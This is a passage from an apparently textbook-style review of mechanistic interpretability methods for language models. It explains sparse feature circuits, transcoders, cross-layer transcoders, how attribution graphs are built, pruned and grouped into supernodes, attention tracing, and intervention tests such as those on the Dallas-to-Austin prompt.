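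The scores also leave out the first third of the network, because features in the early layers mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. The held-out test therefore shows that the later part of the circuit works on new sentences. The early part of the diagram partly reflects which words were in the original sentences.

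Ablating a few of the circuits' feature nodes destroyed the models' performance, even with every error node left in place. Achieving the same effect by ablating neurons took hundreds of them in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma 2 2B.

A circuit that people can label by hand has to be smaller still. For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues chose thresholds that left 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma 2 2B, and both circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start or end of a relative clause or prepositional phrase, and others promote singular or plural verbs. The circuits link subject to verb by two routes. On one, the features for the subject's number promote matching verbs in general. On the other, the boundary features help carry the number to the end of the clause, where the model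 predicts the verb. Gemma 2 2B also has features that detect the number of a noun phrase and stay active until the phrase ends.

In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that the circuits for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase shared over 85% of their features, including many that detected both kinds of phrase. The circuits for the other two sentence structures, which have no phrase between subject and verb, overlapped less with these. But many of the features for noun number and verb number appeared again in the circuit for simple sentences.

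This overlap is more specific than the shared heads that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium, but it is still a count of shared parts, with no transfer test. The count covers only the features with the largest effects, in circuits that account for about a fifth of the model's performance.

Hanna and Mueller applied the same method to garden path sentences, which lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill seems to be what the politician signed, until a continuation such as "was" makes it the subject of a new clause. Their Pythia-70M circuit for such sentences had 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48. A circuit for a similar type ("The guitarist knew the song") had 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20. A score far above 1 is also a problem, like one near 0. It means the circuit exaggerates the model's preference, presumably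 because it lacks features that push the other way. Hanna and Mueller accept that they did not capture the full mechanism, and estimate that a score near 1 would take many hundreds of features.

The features they did find included some for each reading of the sentence, and these were active at the same time. The model did not reuse them when it then had to answer a question about the sentence, so two tasks about the same words can depend on different features.

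### Deleting features from a classifier

If the labels on the features are right, people should be able to use them to change a model's behaviour predictably. Marks and colleagues tried this in an experiment called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a simple classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels fit both profession and gender. The classifier mostly learned gender. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the Pythia-70M version's predictions matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession only 61.9%.

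They computed a circuit for the classifier and read through its features. Of the 67 features in the Pythia-70M circuit, they judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as one that promotes words like "husband" and "née" in biographies of women. For Gemma 2 2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. They set the irrelevant features to zero and then, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

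| Classifier | Pythia-70M: all | Pythia-70M: worst group | Gemma 2 2B: all | Gemma 2 2B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Features deleted | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Features deleted, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

The figures are accuracies for predicting profession on the balanced set, and the worst group is the one of the four gender and profession combinations on which the classifier was least accurate. Deleting the same number of random features had almost no effect. Neurons were too hard to interpret for anyone to choose which ones to delete. Even when the researchers used the balanced labels to pick the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender signal, deleting them from Pythia-70M raised accuracy to only 75.5%.

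People used the labels to predict correctly how the classifier would behave on a kind of data it had not been trained on, but the task may have been too easy to reveal much about circuits. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, reports that deleting only the ten features found directly after the embedding layer, which respond to individual tokens, gives Pythia-70M an accuracy of 85.6%, close to the 88.5% from deleting all 55. Without using features at all, a classifier trained on biographies with the pronouns and gendered titles removed reached 93.7%, with 89.2% for the worst group. The post attributes this to the dataset, not the method, but the result means that the experiment mostly tested labels for words and hardly tested the intermediate steps that a circuit diagram is meant to show.

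In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to remove stereotypes about race, gender and profession from Gemma 2 9B while keeping its ability to recognise which group a name suggests. Deleting features with high attribution scores reduced the stereotypes about professions and left this ability intact. For stereotypes about education, deleting features chosen by simple correlation worked better, so the features with the largest estimated effects are not always the best ones to remove.

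### Thousands of circuits without a chosen task

In all these experiments, a person chose the task. Marks and colleagues also automated that step for Pythia-70M. They collected places in a large body of text where the model predicted the next token correctly and confidently, in some runs with a probability above 90%. They left out cases where the model could have copied a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. An algorithm then clustered the rest by the model's internal activity or gradients, and the researchers computed a circuit for each cluster. This produced thousands of circuits, nearly all unlabeled.

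In two clusters that the researchers examined by hand, the circuit combines different mechanisms. In one cluster, the model continues a numbered list, for example with "4" after "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2" and "Chapter 3". Its circuit contains general features that turn a number into its successor and narrow features that respond only to a repeated pattern around one particular number. In the other cluster, the model predicts the word "to", and two groups of features affect the output separately. One group responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". The other responds to an object between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to".

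Marks and colleagues say evaluating these clusters and circuits remains an open problem. The scale of the result shows that the method takes little compute to run, but most of the circuits are untested.

### Why Dunefsky and colleagues moved to transcoders

An SAE describes activations but does not explain how an MLP block turns one set of activations into another. Thousands of neurons lie between a feature just before the block and a feature just after it, and each SAE feature usually involves many of them. The gradient from one feature to the other depends on which neurons are active, so it can change between inputs.

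Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one prompt may show that this feature activates a later one, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature could be active on another prompt without having this effect. Averaging over many prompts gives a general picture but loses information about each one.

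A transcoder has nearly the same form as an SAE:

z = ReLU(Ex + c)

TC(x) = Dz + b

Here x is the input of the MLP block, and training pushes TC(x) towards the block's output by minimising

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The trained transcoder can take the place of the MLP block. It is much wider than the block, but only a few of its features are active at a time, and each one has a simple effect. Suppose feature i in an early layer has an activation zᵢ and an output direction dᵢ (its column in D). It adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream. A later feature j reads the stream by taking the dot product with its own input direction eⱼ (its row in E). The stream is a plain sum, so the contribution of feature i to feature j is

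contribution = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The dot product in brackets is a weight that depends only on the trained transcoders, so only zᵢ changes with the prompt. In an invented example, the weight from the Polish surname feature to a later feature is 0.5. On a prompt where the Polish surname feature has an activation of 3.0, it contributes 1.5, and on a prompt with no surnames it contributes nothing. A researcher can also look up the weight from an English surname feature to the same later feature without running any prompt. If that weight is 0.4, the later feature probably responds to surnames in general.

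A strong fixed weight between two features may not be enough to activate the later one, which is active only if its combined inputs exceed a threshold. The formula also covers only direct connections between features at the same token. When the influence passes through an attention head to another token, it depends on the head's attention between the two tokens, which varies with the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention values from the model's run on that prompt and treat them as given.

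The researchers also had to show that transcoders were no worse than SAEs in other respects. On GPT-2 small and two Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders matched or beat SAEs at preserving the model's predictions for a given number of active features. The researchers had tuned the training settings on transcoders, which may have given transcoders an advantage. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each type from Pythia-410M, they could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

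### What the transcoder circuits revealed

To test whether the circuits were informative, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what feature 355 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small responds to without seeing any text that activated it. They started from one such text, identified only by its number, and traced which earlier features had activated feature 355. They could tell from the weights which tokens would most activate each feature in the first layer. The circuit led back to features for an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon, in that order, so they guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons in lists of academic citations. The texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

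The guess came from a circuit on one prompt, supported by a second, and it held for other prompts. This is useful evidence, although the first-layer features revealed much about the hidden text. The researchers repeated the exercise on other features under stricter rules that excluded this information.

They also re-examined a task that earlier work had explained with neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a two-digit number above 37. Both studies found that the MLP block in layer 10 is important for this task. It receives information about the starting year through head 9.1. Over 100 such prompts, a handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, while it took far more neurons to do the same. The most important features each respond to starting years in a certain range and raise the logits of the years after that range.

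Adding the 24th feature to the diagram sharply reduced its performance, because that feature raised the logits of all years about equally. The full transcoder also did not match the original MLP block, so part of what the block does on this task is missing from the transcoder's features.

Dunefsky and colleagues studied only a few cases and used a separate transcoder for each layer. The 2025 attribution graphs use cross-layer transcoders instead. Both methods treat attention patterns as fixed, so their circuits can show what head 9.1 carries from the starting year to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attends to that year.

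## How an attribution graph is built and reduced to a diagram, 2025

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*. They kept the basic idea of the 2024 transcoder circuits but changed the transcoders, added error nodes and developed a new way to prune the graph. They applied the method to 18L, an 18-layer research model, and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The full graph for one short prompt can have millions of arrows, and each stage of reducing it to a diagram that readers can take in at a glance leaves something out.

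### Cross-layer transcoders

Whereas a 2024 transcoder imitates a single MLP block, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) imitates all of a model's MLP blocks together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed output of that layer's MLP block and of every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

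a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ then draws on the features of all layers up to that point:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

A feature in layer 2 therefore has one output direction for layer 2, another for layer 3, and so on. Training minimises the sum of two losses. If y(ℓ) is the true MLP output and L is the number of layers, they are

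reconstruction loss = ‖ŷ(1) − y(1)‖² + … + ‖ŷ(L) − y(L)‖²

sparsity loss = λ × the sum over all features of tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

Here dᵢ is all of feature i's output directions joined into one long vector, and λ and c are constants. tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. When the product in the brackets is 3, the feature adds 0.995λ to the penalty, and doubling its activation raises that contribution by less than 1%. Each strongly active feature adds nearly λ, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features but still changes smoothly. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the output directions, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

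Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes. The largest had these properties:

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

CLTs require a lot of compute. The researchers estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for the open model Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. The main benefit is shorter chains of features. Models often amplify the same information across many layers, and with a separate transcoder for each layer, every repetition becomes a new node. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from the prompt to the output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. One path in the per-layer graph had seven steps between Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced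 to features in layer 1.

The model may not take the shorter path. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this. If the original model works this way too, the CLT diagram is easier to read but shows the wrong steps.

### The replacement model and its local version

Researchers can use a trained CLT to build a replacement model, in which the CLT's reconstructions replace the original model's MLP outputs and the attention heads run as usual. Ameisen and colleagues compared the most probable next token in the original and replacement models. For the largest CLT on 18L, the tokens matched on about 50% of the test prompts.

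The researchers sampled these prompts at random from a public collection of text and kept only cases where 18L predicted the right token with a probability below 80%, to exclude trivial predictions. The figure is therefore not an estimate for ordinary text. Excluding confident predictions probably lowers the agreement, and excluding wrong ones probably raises it.

Errors also compound in the replacement model. The CLT learned from activations in the original model, but here each layer receives activations that the errors of earlier layers have already distorted. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore construct a closer copy, the local replacement model, with three changes:

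1. **Error terms.** At every token and layer, they add the difference between the true MLP output and its reconstruction, as a fixed vector.
2. **Frozen attention.** Each head keeps the attention pattern it had when the original model processed the prompt.
3. **Frozen normalisation.** A transformer rescales the residual stream before a head or MLP block reads it, by dividing it by a measure of its size. The local replacement model uses the divisors from the original run.

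On this prompt, every activation and logit in the local replacement model matches the original model exactly. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right. A badly trained CLT would match just as well, but with larger error terms. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. Only intervention tests can show whether the two models also respond alike when someone changes a feature.

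Freezing attention and normalisation makes the arrows easy to define. Both normally depend on the activations in a non-linear way. Once they are held constant, the only non-linear step left is the threshold inside each feature, and one feature's influence on another can be calculated by multiplying and adding fixed numbers.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model, with four types of node:

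- **Feature nodes** stand for features active at a particular token. A feature active at three tokens has three nodes.
- **Embedding nodes** stand for the tokens of the prompt.
- **Error nodes** stand for the error terms. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.
- **Output nodes** stand for the logits of likely next tokens. By default, the open-source software on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page includes the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%, with a limit of ten.

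As in the 2024 transcoder circuits, the edge from a source feature s to a target t is the source's activation multiplied by a linear weight:

edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The weight is the sum of the contributions from all routes between the source's output directions and the target's input direction. A route can stay in the residual stream or pass through one or more attention heads, and each head multiplies the signal by its frozen attention. In an invented example, feature S1 has an activation of 5.0 at an early token, and a single head carries its signal to the token where feature T is active. The head's attention to the early token is 0.4. S1's output direction, once transformed by the head's matrices, has a dot product of 2.0 with T's input direction. The weight is 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.8, and multiplying it by S1's activation gives an edge of 5.0 × 0.8 = 4.0.

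A feature's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation, the value it has before the threshold, because everything in the residual stream at that point comes from a token, an earlier feature or an error term, and each of these reaches the feature through linear paths. If T has only two incoming edges, one of 4.0 and one of −2.0 from a feature S2, its pre-activation is 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0. T is then active if its threshold is 1.5, but with a threshold of 2.5 it would be inactive and would not appear in the graph.

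For each target, the software computes all the incoming edges in one backward pass, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes. With this limit, a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion.

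### Influence and pruning

To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output along every path through the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and then divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they add up to 1. The result is a matrix A, whose entries give the share of each target's input that comes from each source. A covers direct edges, A² covers paths of two edges, A³ covers paths of three, and so on. The sum over paths of every length is

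B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A node's influence is its entry in B for the output node. If there are several output nodes, it is the average of those entries, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

We can continue the example. T's inputs of 4.0 and −2.0 become shares of 2/3 for S1 and 1/3 for S2. Suppose the graph has one output node, which receives 0.6 of its input from T, 0.1 directly from S1 and 0.3 from an error node. Then

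influence of S1 = 0.1 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.5

influence of S2 = 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2

T has an influence of 0.6 and the error node 0.3. S2's influence is positive even though S2 counteracts T, because the calculation discards signs. A node with high influence may therefore either support or oppose the output.

The pruning algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying the edge's share of its target node's input by that node's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they make up 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The researchers chose both thresholds by hand and describe them as arbitrary.

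Two scores show how much of the graph comes from features and tokens, and not from errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from tokens. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens, averaged over the nodes with their influence as weights. Suppose S1 and S2 receive all their input from tokens. The replacement score is then 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The output node has a weight of 1, so the completeness score is

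(1 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.87

Pruned nodes count as errors. If pruning removes S2, the replacement score drops to 0.5 and the completeness score to 0.76. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit. For example, on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the CLT graph and the per-layer graph had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37).

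The effect of the pruning threshold is clear on another prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which continues with "SG":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Later in 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, reviewed several replications of the method. In their tests on GPT-2, CLTs generally gave better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. They also found it better to train transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as a researcher wants in the final graph, then prune the extra ones.

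### From the graph to a diagram: the acronym example

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people have to finish reducing it to a diagram. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model cannot have memorised its acronym.

Researchers first label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active, the tokens it promotes and the features connected to it. Features in early layers are often active on a particular word, such as "Digital", while those in late layers often promote a particular token and have labels such as "say DAG". An underscore in a label stands for any letter, so a feature labeled "say _A" promotes tokens whose second letter is A. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder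 to label.

The labels given to features can be wrong. While studying addition, the researchers found a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Based on examples of text, they had labeled it as representing any sum ending in 5. They could correct the mistake because they could test every two-digit addition, but most features have no such complete set of cases to test.

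The researchers then group features into supernodes. Three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. For this prompt it matters only that the word begins with D, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers combine them into one supernode. Ideally, the features in a supernode promote one another and affect later nodes in the same direction. The strength of an arrow between two supernodes is the average share of input that features in the second receive from the first, with more weight given to features whose input comes mostly from outside their own group.

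A supernode can also contain features with unrelated meanings. In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. The researchers grouped it with the others only because of what it does on that prompt.

The acronym diagram has three main paths, one for each letter. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the right letter in the right position. These feed into a "say DAG" feature and the DAG logit, in some cases through a "say DA_" feature. Attention heads carry the information from each word to the end of the prompt. Features that respond to being inside an acronym, or after an N at the start of one, also raise the logit. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the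 graph cannot show.

Finally, the researchers choose which boxes and arrows to draw. They often leave out parts they consider boring but necessary, such as features for "this is a math problem" in an addition prompt. For this reason, they do not measure how much of the model's output the diagram explains.

Another example suggests that the gap between a graph and its diagram can be large. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) examine a public graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma 2 2B. Their version of the graph has 1,182 features after filtering by influence, while the handmade diagram for the same prompt has 21 features in five supernodes. The diagram's completeness score is 0.70, but its replacement score is only 0.30, so most of the influence reaching the output passes through something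 outside the diagram.

### What the finished diagram leaves out

A diagram made in this way is partial for five reasons, which arise at different stages:

| What is missing | Stage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity the features do not reproduce | Training the CLT | Nearly all the nodes on a garbled request for malware were error nodes |
| Why the heads attend where they do | Building the local replacement model | The influence of "National" in the acronym prompt |
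| Features that stay inactive | Building the graph | "Can't answer" features when the model answers a question |
| Nodes and edges with little influence | Pruning | 181 nodes in the "SG" graph, when the threshold falls from 95% to 80% |
| Nodes that people consider dull | Drawing the diagram | "This is a math problem" |

Researchers can undo the last two omissions by lowering the pruning threshold or drawing more boxes. The other three are harder to repair. An error node has no incoming edges, so researchers cannot trace the graph back past it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the malware request, Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the features connected with refusal. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to follow the important circuits.

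A replacement model that imitates the original's output more closely does not necessarily solve this. When Lindsey and colleagues trained one for GPT-2 directly on the model's predictions, the difference between the two models' output probabilities shrank by about 40%, but the replacement score fell from 0.72 to 0.71.

The standard attribution graph contains only active features and omits tens of millions of inactive ones, but a feature's inactivity can cause an output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar people and known answers suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, we need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant inactive features by comparing pairs of prompts, one naming Michael Jordan and the other an invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active on at least one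 prompt in each pair. This works if a researcher already has an idea of which prompts to compare.

Attribution graphs don't explain attention, which can make them almost useless. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but leaves out the interesting part, how it selected which word to copy. Earlier studies of induction heads had already explained this behaviour, so in this case the attribution graph explains less than earlier work did.

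### Tracing attention

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to include the causes of attention. A head's attention from a query position q to a key position k depends on a score computed from the two residual streams:

score = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

W combines the head's query and key matrices. If each residual stream is a sum of feature directions v multiplied by their activations a, plus a baseline and an error, the product splits into one term for every pair of parts. The term for feature i at the query position and feature j at the key position is

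aᵢ × aⱼ × (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Sorting these terms by size shows which pairs of features drew the head's attention to that token.

Researchers also need to know which heads to examine. An edge between transcoder features several layers apart can pass through many sequences of heads, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by replacing the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each path then includes at most one head, so each head's contribution is easy to calculate. However, the path through an MLP block is no longer linear, so an edge may reflect conditions specific to the prompt. They also tried methods closer to transcoders, but these accumulated larger errors.

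On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy the name search both for any name and for the name of an aunt or uncle. A separate set of heads had earlier marked "Sally" as a word that follows "Aunt". To test this explanation, the researchers chose 3 to 10% of the model's heads and reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features only where those heads calculate their attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

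Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they conflict. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the attention calculation changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones.

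The explanation of attention is still incomplete. The tokens in a prompt compete for a head's attention, so a full explanation must also cover why the head gave the alternatives little attention, and researchers still have to look for those reasons by hand. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads respond to "correct answer" features on the option "1945". They could only partly trace how those features arise, because error nodes hid the connections to other tokens.

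### Grouping features automatically

Reading one graph takes an experienced person about two hours, much of it spent labelling and grouping features. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their output directions or by their edges, but found no automatic method that could make all the groups they needed.

Birardi and Paulo group features by how they respond to four or five related prompts, which a language model writes. On the Dallas prompt, one feature is active on the word "is". On the other prompts it is also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the software labels it "Say (capital)" rather than as a feature for the word "is". Fixed rules assign each feature a role and a name, and features with the same role and name form a supernode.

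For the Dallas graph, this method put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The resulting diagram had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the diagram made by hand. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, an earlier account of the method, notes that these scores depend almost entirely on which features a diagram includes rather than how it groups them. The automatic diagram has over 20 times as many features, so its higher scores do not show that its groups are better.

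An experiment that swaps one state for another is more informative. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 US states, suppressed the features for the original state and amplified the features for Texas. They compared three ways of choosing the features to amplify:

| Features amplified | Prompts on which the answer became "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Automatic supernodes | 40 of 49 |
| Supernodes made by hand | 38 of 49 |
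| Features with the most influence, without grouping | 6 of 49 |

Random features never produced the change. Across all pairs of states, the automatic groups produced the intended capital in 73% of cases. The success rate was 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names. The groups evidently contain features that carry the concepts in their labels. The experiment does not test whether the arrows between the groups are right, or whether every feature in a group is needed. All four tasks have the same two-step structure. The earlier version of the method failed on a French prompt until its author added French test prompts and made some corrections by hand.

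In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) compare features by the places in text where they are most active. They represent each feature as a weighted set of points, one for each place, using the model's activations at all layers as coordinates. The distance between two features is the least total movement of weight needed to turn one set of points into the other. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the features into supernodes.

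To test the groups, a language model described what half of a supernode's features had in common. It then had to pick out the remaining members from a mixture with other features. This table shows how often it succeeded:

| Grouping method | Gemma 2 2B, 50 nodes | Gemma 2 2B, 200 nodes | GPT-2 small, 50 nodes | GPT-2 small, 200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 60% | 64% | 69% | 74% |
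| Best method using output directions | 55% | 62% | 69% | 72% |
| A language model chooses the groups | 58% | too large | 65% | too large |

The improvement is small, and the test measures only whether features in a group have a similar meaning. In the acronym example, the "Digital" features belonged together because they had the same effect on later nodes. Two features could respond to the same text but have opposite effects on the output, and the test would not detect the difference.

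### Open tools

In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library for attribution graphs. Participants in its fellowship programme led the work, together with Decode Research. The website Neuronpedia lets people make and explore graphs without installing anything, and users had generated over 7,000 of them by the time of Lindsey and colleagues' review.

According to PyPI, the library now supports models with up to 27 billion parameters, although many have only per-layer transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders are available for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 20B. Pruning is automatic and uses the same 80% and 98% thresholds as the original method. Users still create supernodes by hand, by holding down a key and clicking nodes.

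Training a new CLT remains the most demanding step. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open library for this in *CLT-Forge*. They trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 chips. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's activations during the training run from about 20 terabytes to around 4. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The library passes its CLTs to circuit-tracer, which builds the graphs with the attention patterns still frozen.

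## What a diagram claims and how interventions test it

A finished diagram combines several claims about a model, and each needs its own evidence. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. The researchers computed an attribution graph to find out.

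### The diagram for the Dallas prompt

Lindsey and colleagues reduced the graph to six supernodes. The features in a supernode often have narrower meanings than its label. In the "capital" supernode, four features respond most strongly to the exact word, while others respond to the idea, for example in a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. One "Texas" feature is active on text about law and government in Texas. One "say Austin" feature is active on text about central Texas landmarks, but it belongs in the "say Austin" supernode because it strongly raises the logit of "Austin".

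The arrows show four paths:

- The "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from the "state" features.
- The "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features.
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together raise the logit of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" features.
- The "Dallas" features also activate the "say Austin" features directly, which is a shortcut that bypasses "Texas".

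Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time. They found such parallel paths on almost every prompt they studied. The diagram also omits parts of the graph that work against the answer, such as a late-layer feature that lowers the logit of "Austin" when it is the likely next token. Such features are common, and the researchers suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence.

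### Six claims

Someone looking at this diagram could take it to support any of six claims:

| Claim | Dallas example | Do the researchers assert it? |
|---|---|---|
| This feature matters here | The "Texas" features help to produce "Austin" | Yes, after testing |
| This feature directly drives that one | "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features | Yes, after testing |
| The output runs through this chain | Dallas → Texas → Austin | Yes, alongside the shortcut |
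| Nothing important is missing | The six supernodes are enough to produce the answer | No |
| No other diagram would do as well | Other features or groups would explain the answer less well | No |
| The same steps serve other inputs | The model finds other capitals in the same way | Not as a general claim |

Even the first three claims begin as hypotheses, because the graph describes the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues assert them only after intervening on the original model.

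They reject the fourth claim, writing that even in their successful cases, their discoveries "only capture a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model".

They do not make the fifth claim either. *Circuit Tracing* says that per-layer transcoders or plain neurons can also produce useful graphs, and that CLT features may not be the simplest way to divide up a computation. For similar questions about cities and capitals, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that carry out steps such as going from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

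On the sixth claim, Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs". The studies show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and the researchers suspect, but cannot guarantee, that it operates in others. Their later review of replications compares attribution graphs to "execution traces", records of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how the model gets from Dallas to Austin, but it does not directly show how models store facts in general.

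### Inhibiting one supernode at a time

To test the first three claims, the researchers inhibited each of five supernodes in turn. They set its features to −2 times their normal activation, then measured the other supernodes and the output. They had chosen the labels and groups beforehand, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

Inhibiting the "Dallas" features reduced the activation of the "Texas" and "say Austin" features to zero, while the other groups kept at least 88% of theirs. According to the figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the most likely answers were then "Albany" (34%) and "Sacramento" (33%), both capitals of other states.

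Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with words that were not capitals. These results support the diagram's division into two branches, one that identifies the state and another that makes the answer a capital.

In one of the five experiments, however, "Austin" still had a probability of 91%. Ameisen and colleagues regard necessity as too strict a test because several mechanisms often contribute to the same output.

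### Constrained patching

These experiments used a technique called constrained patching. A cross-layer transcoder feature contributes to the MLP outputs of many layers, so researchers have to decide where to change it. *Circuit Tracing* describes the procedure:

1. Run the model normally and save its attention patterns and MLP outputs.
2. Choose a range of layers. In each of them, replace the feature's normal contribution to the MLP output with the new one.
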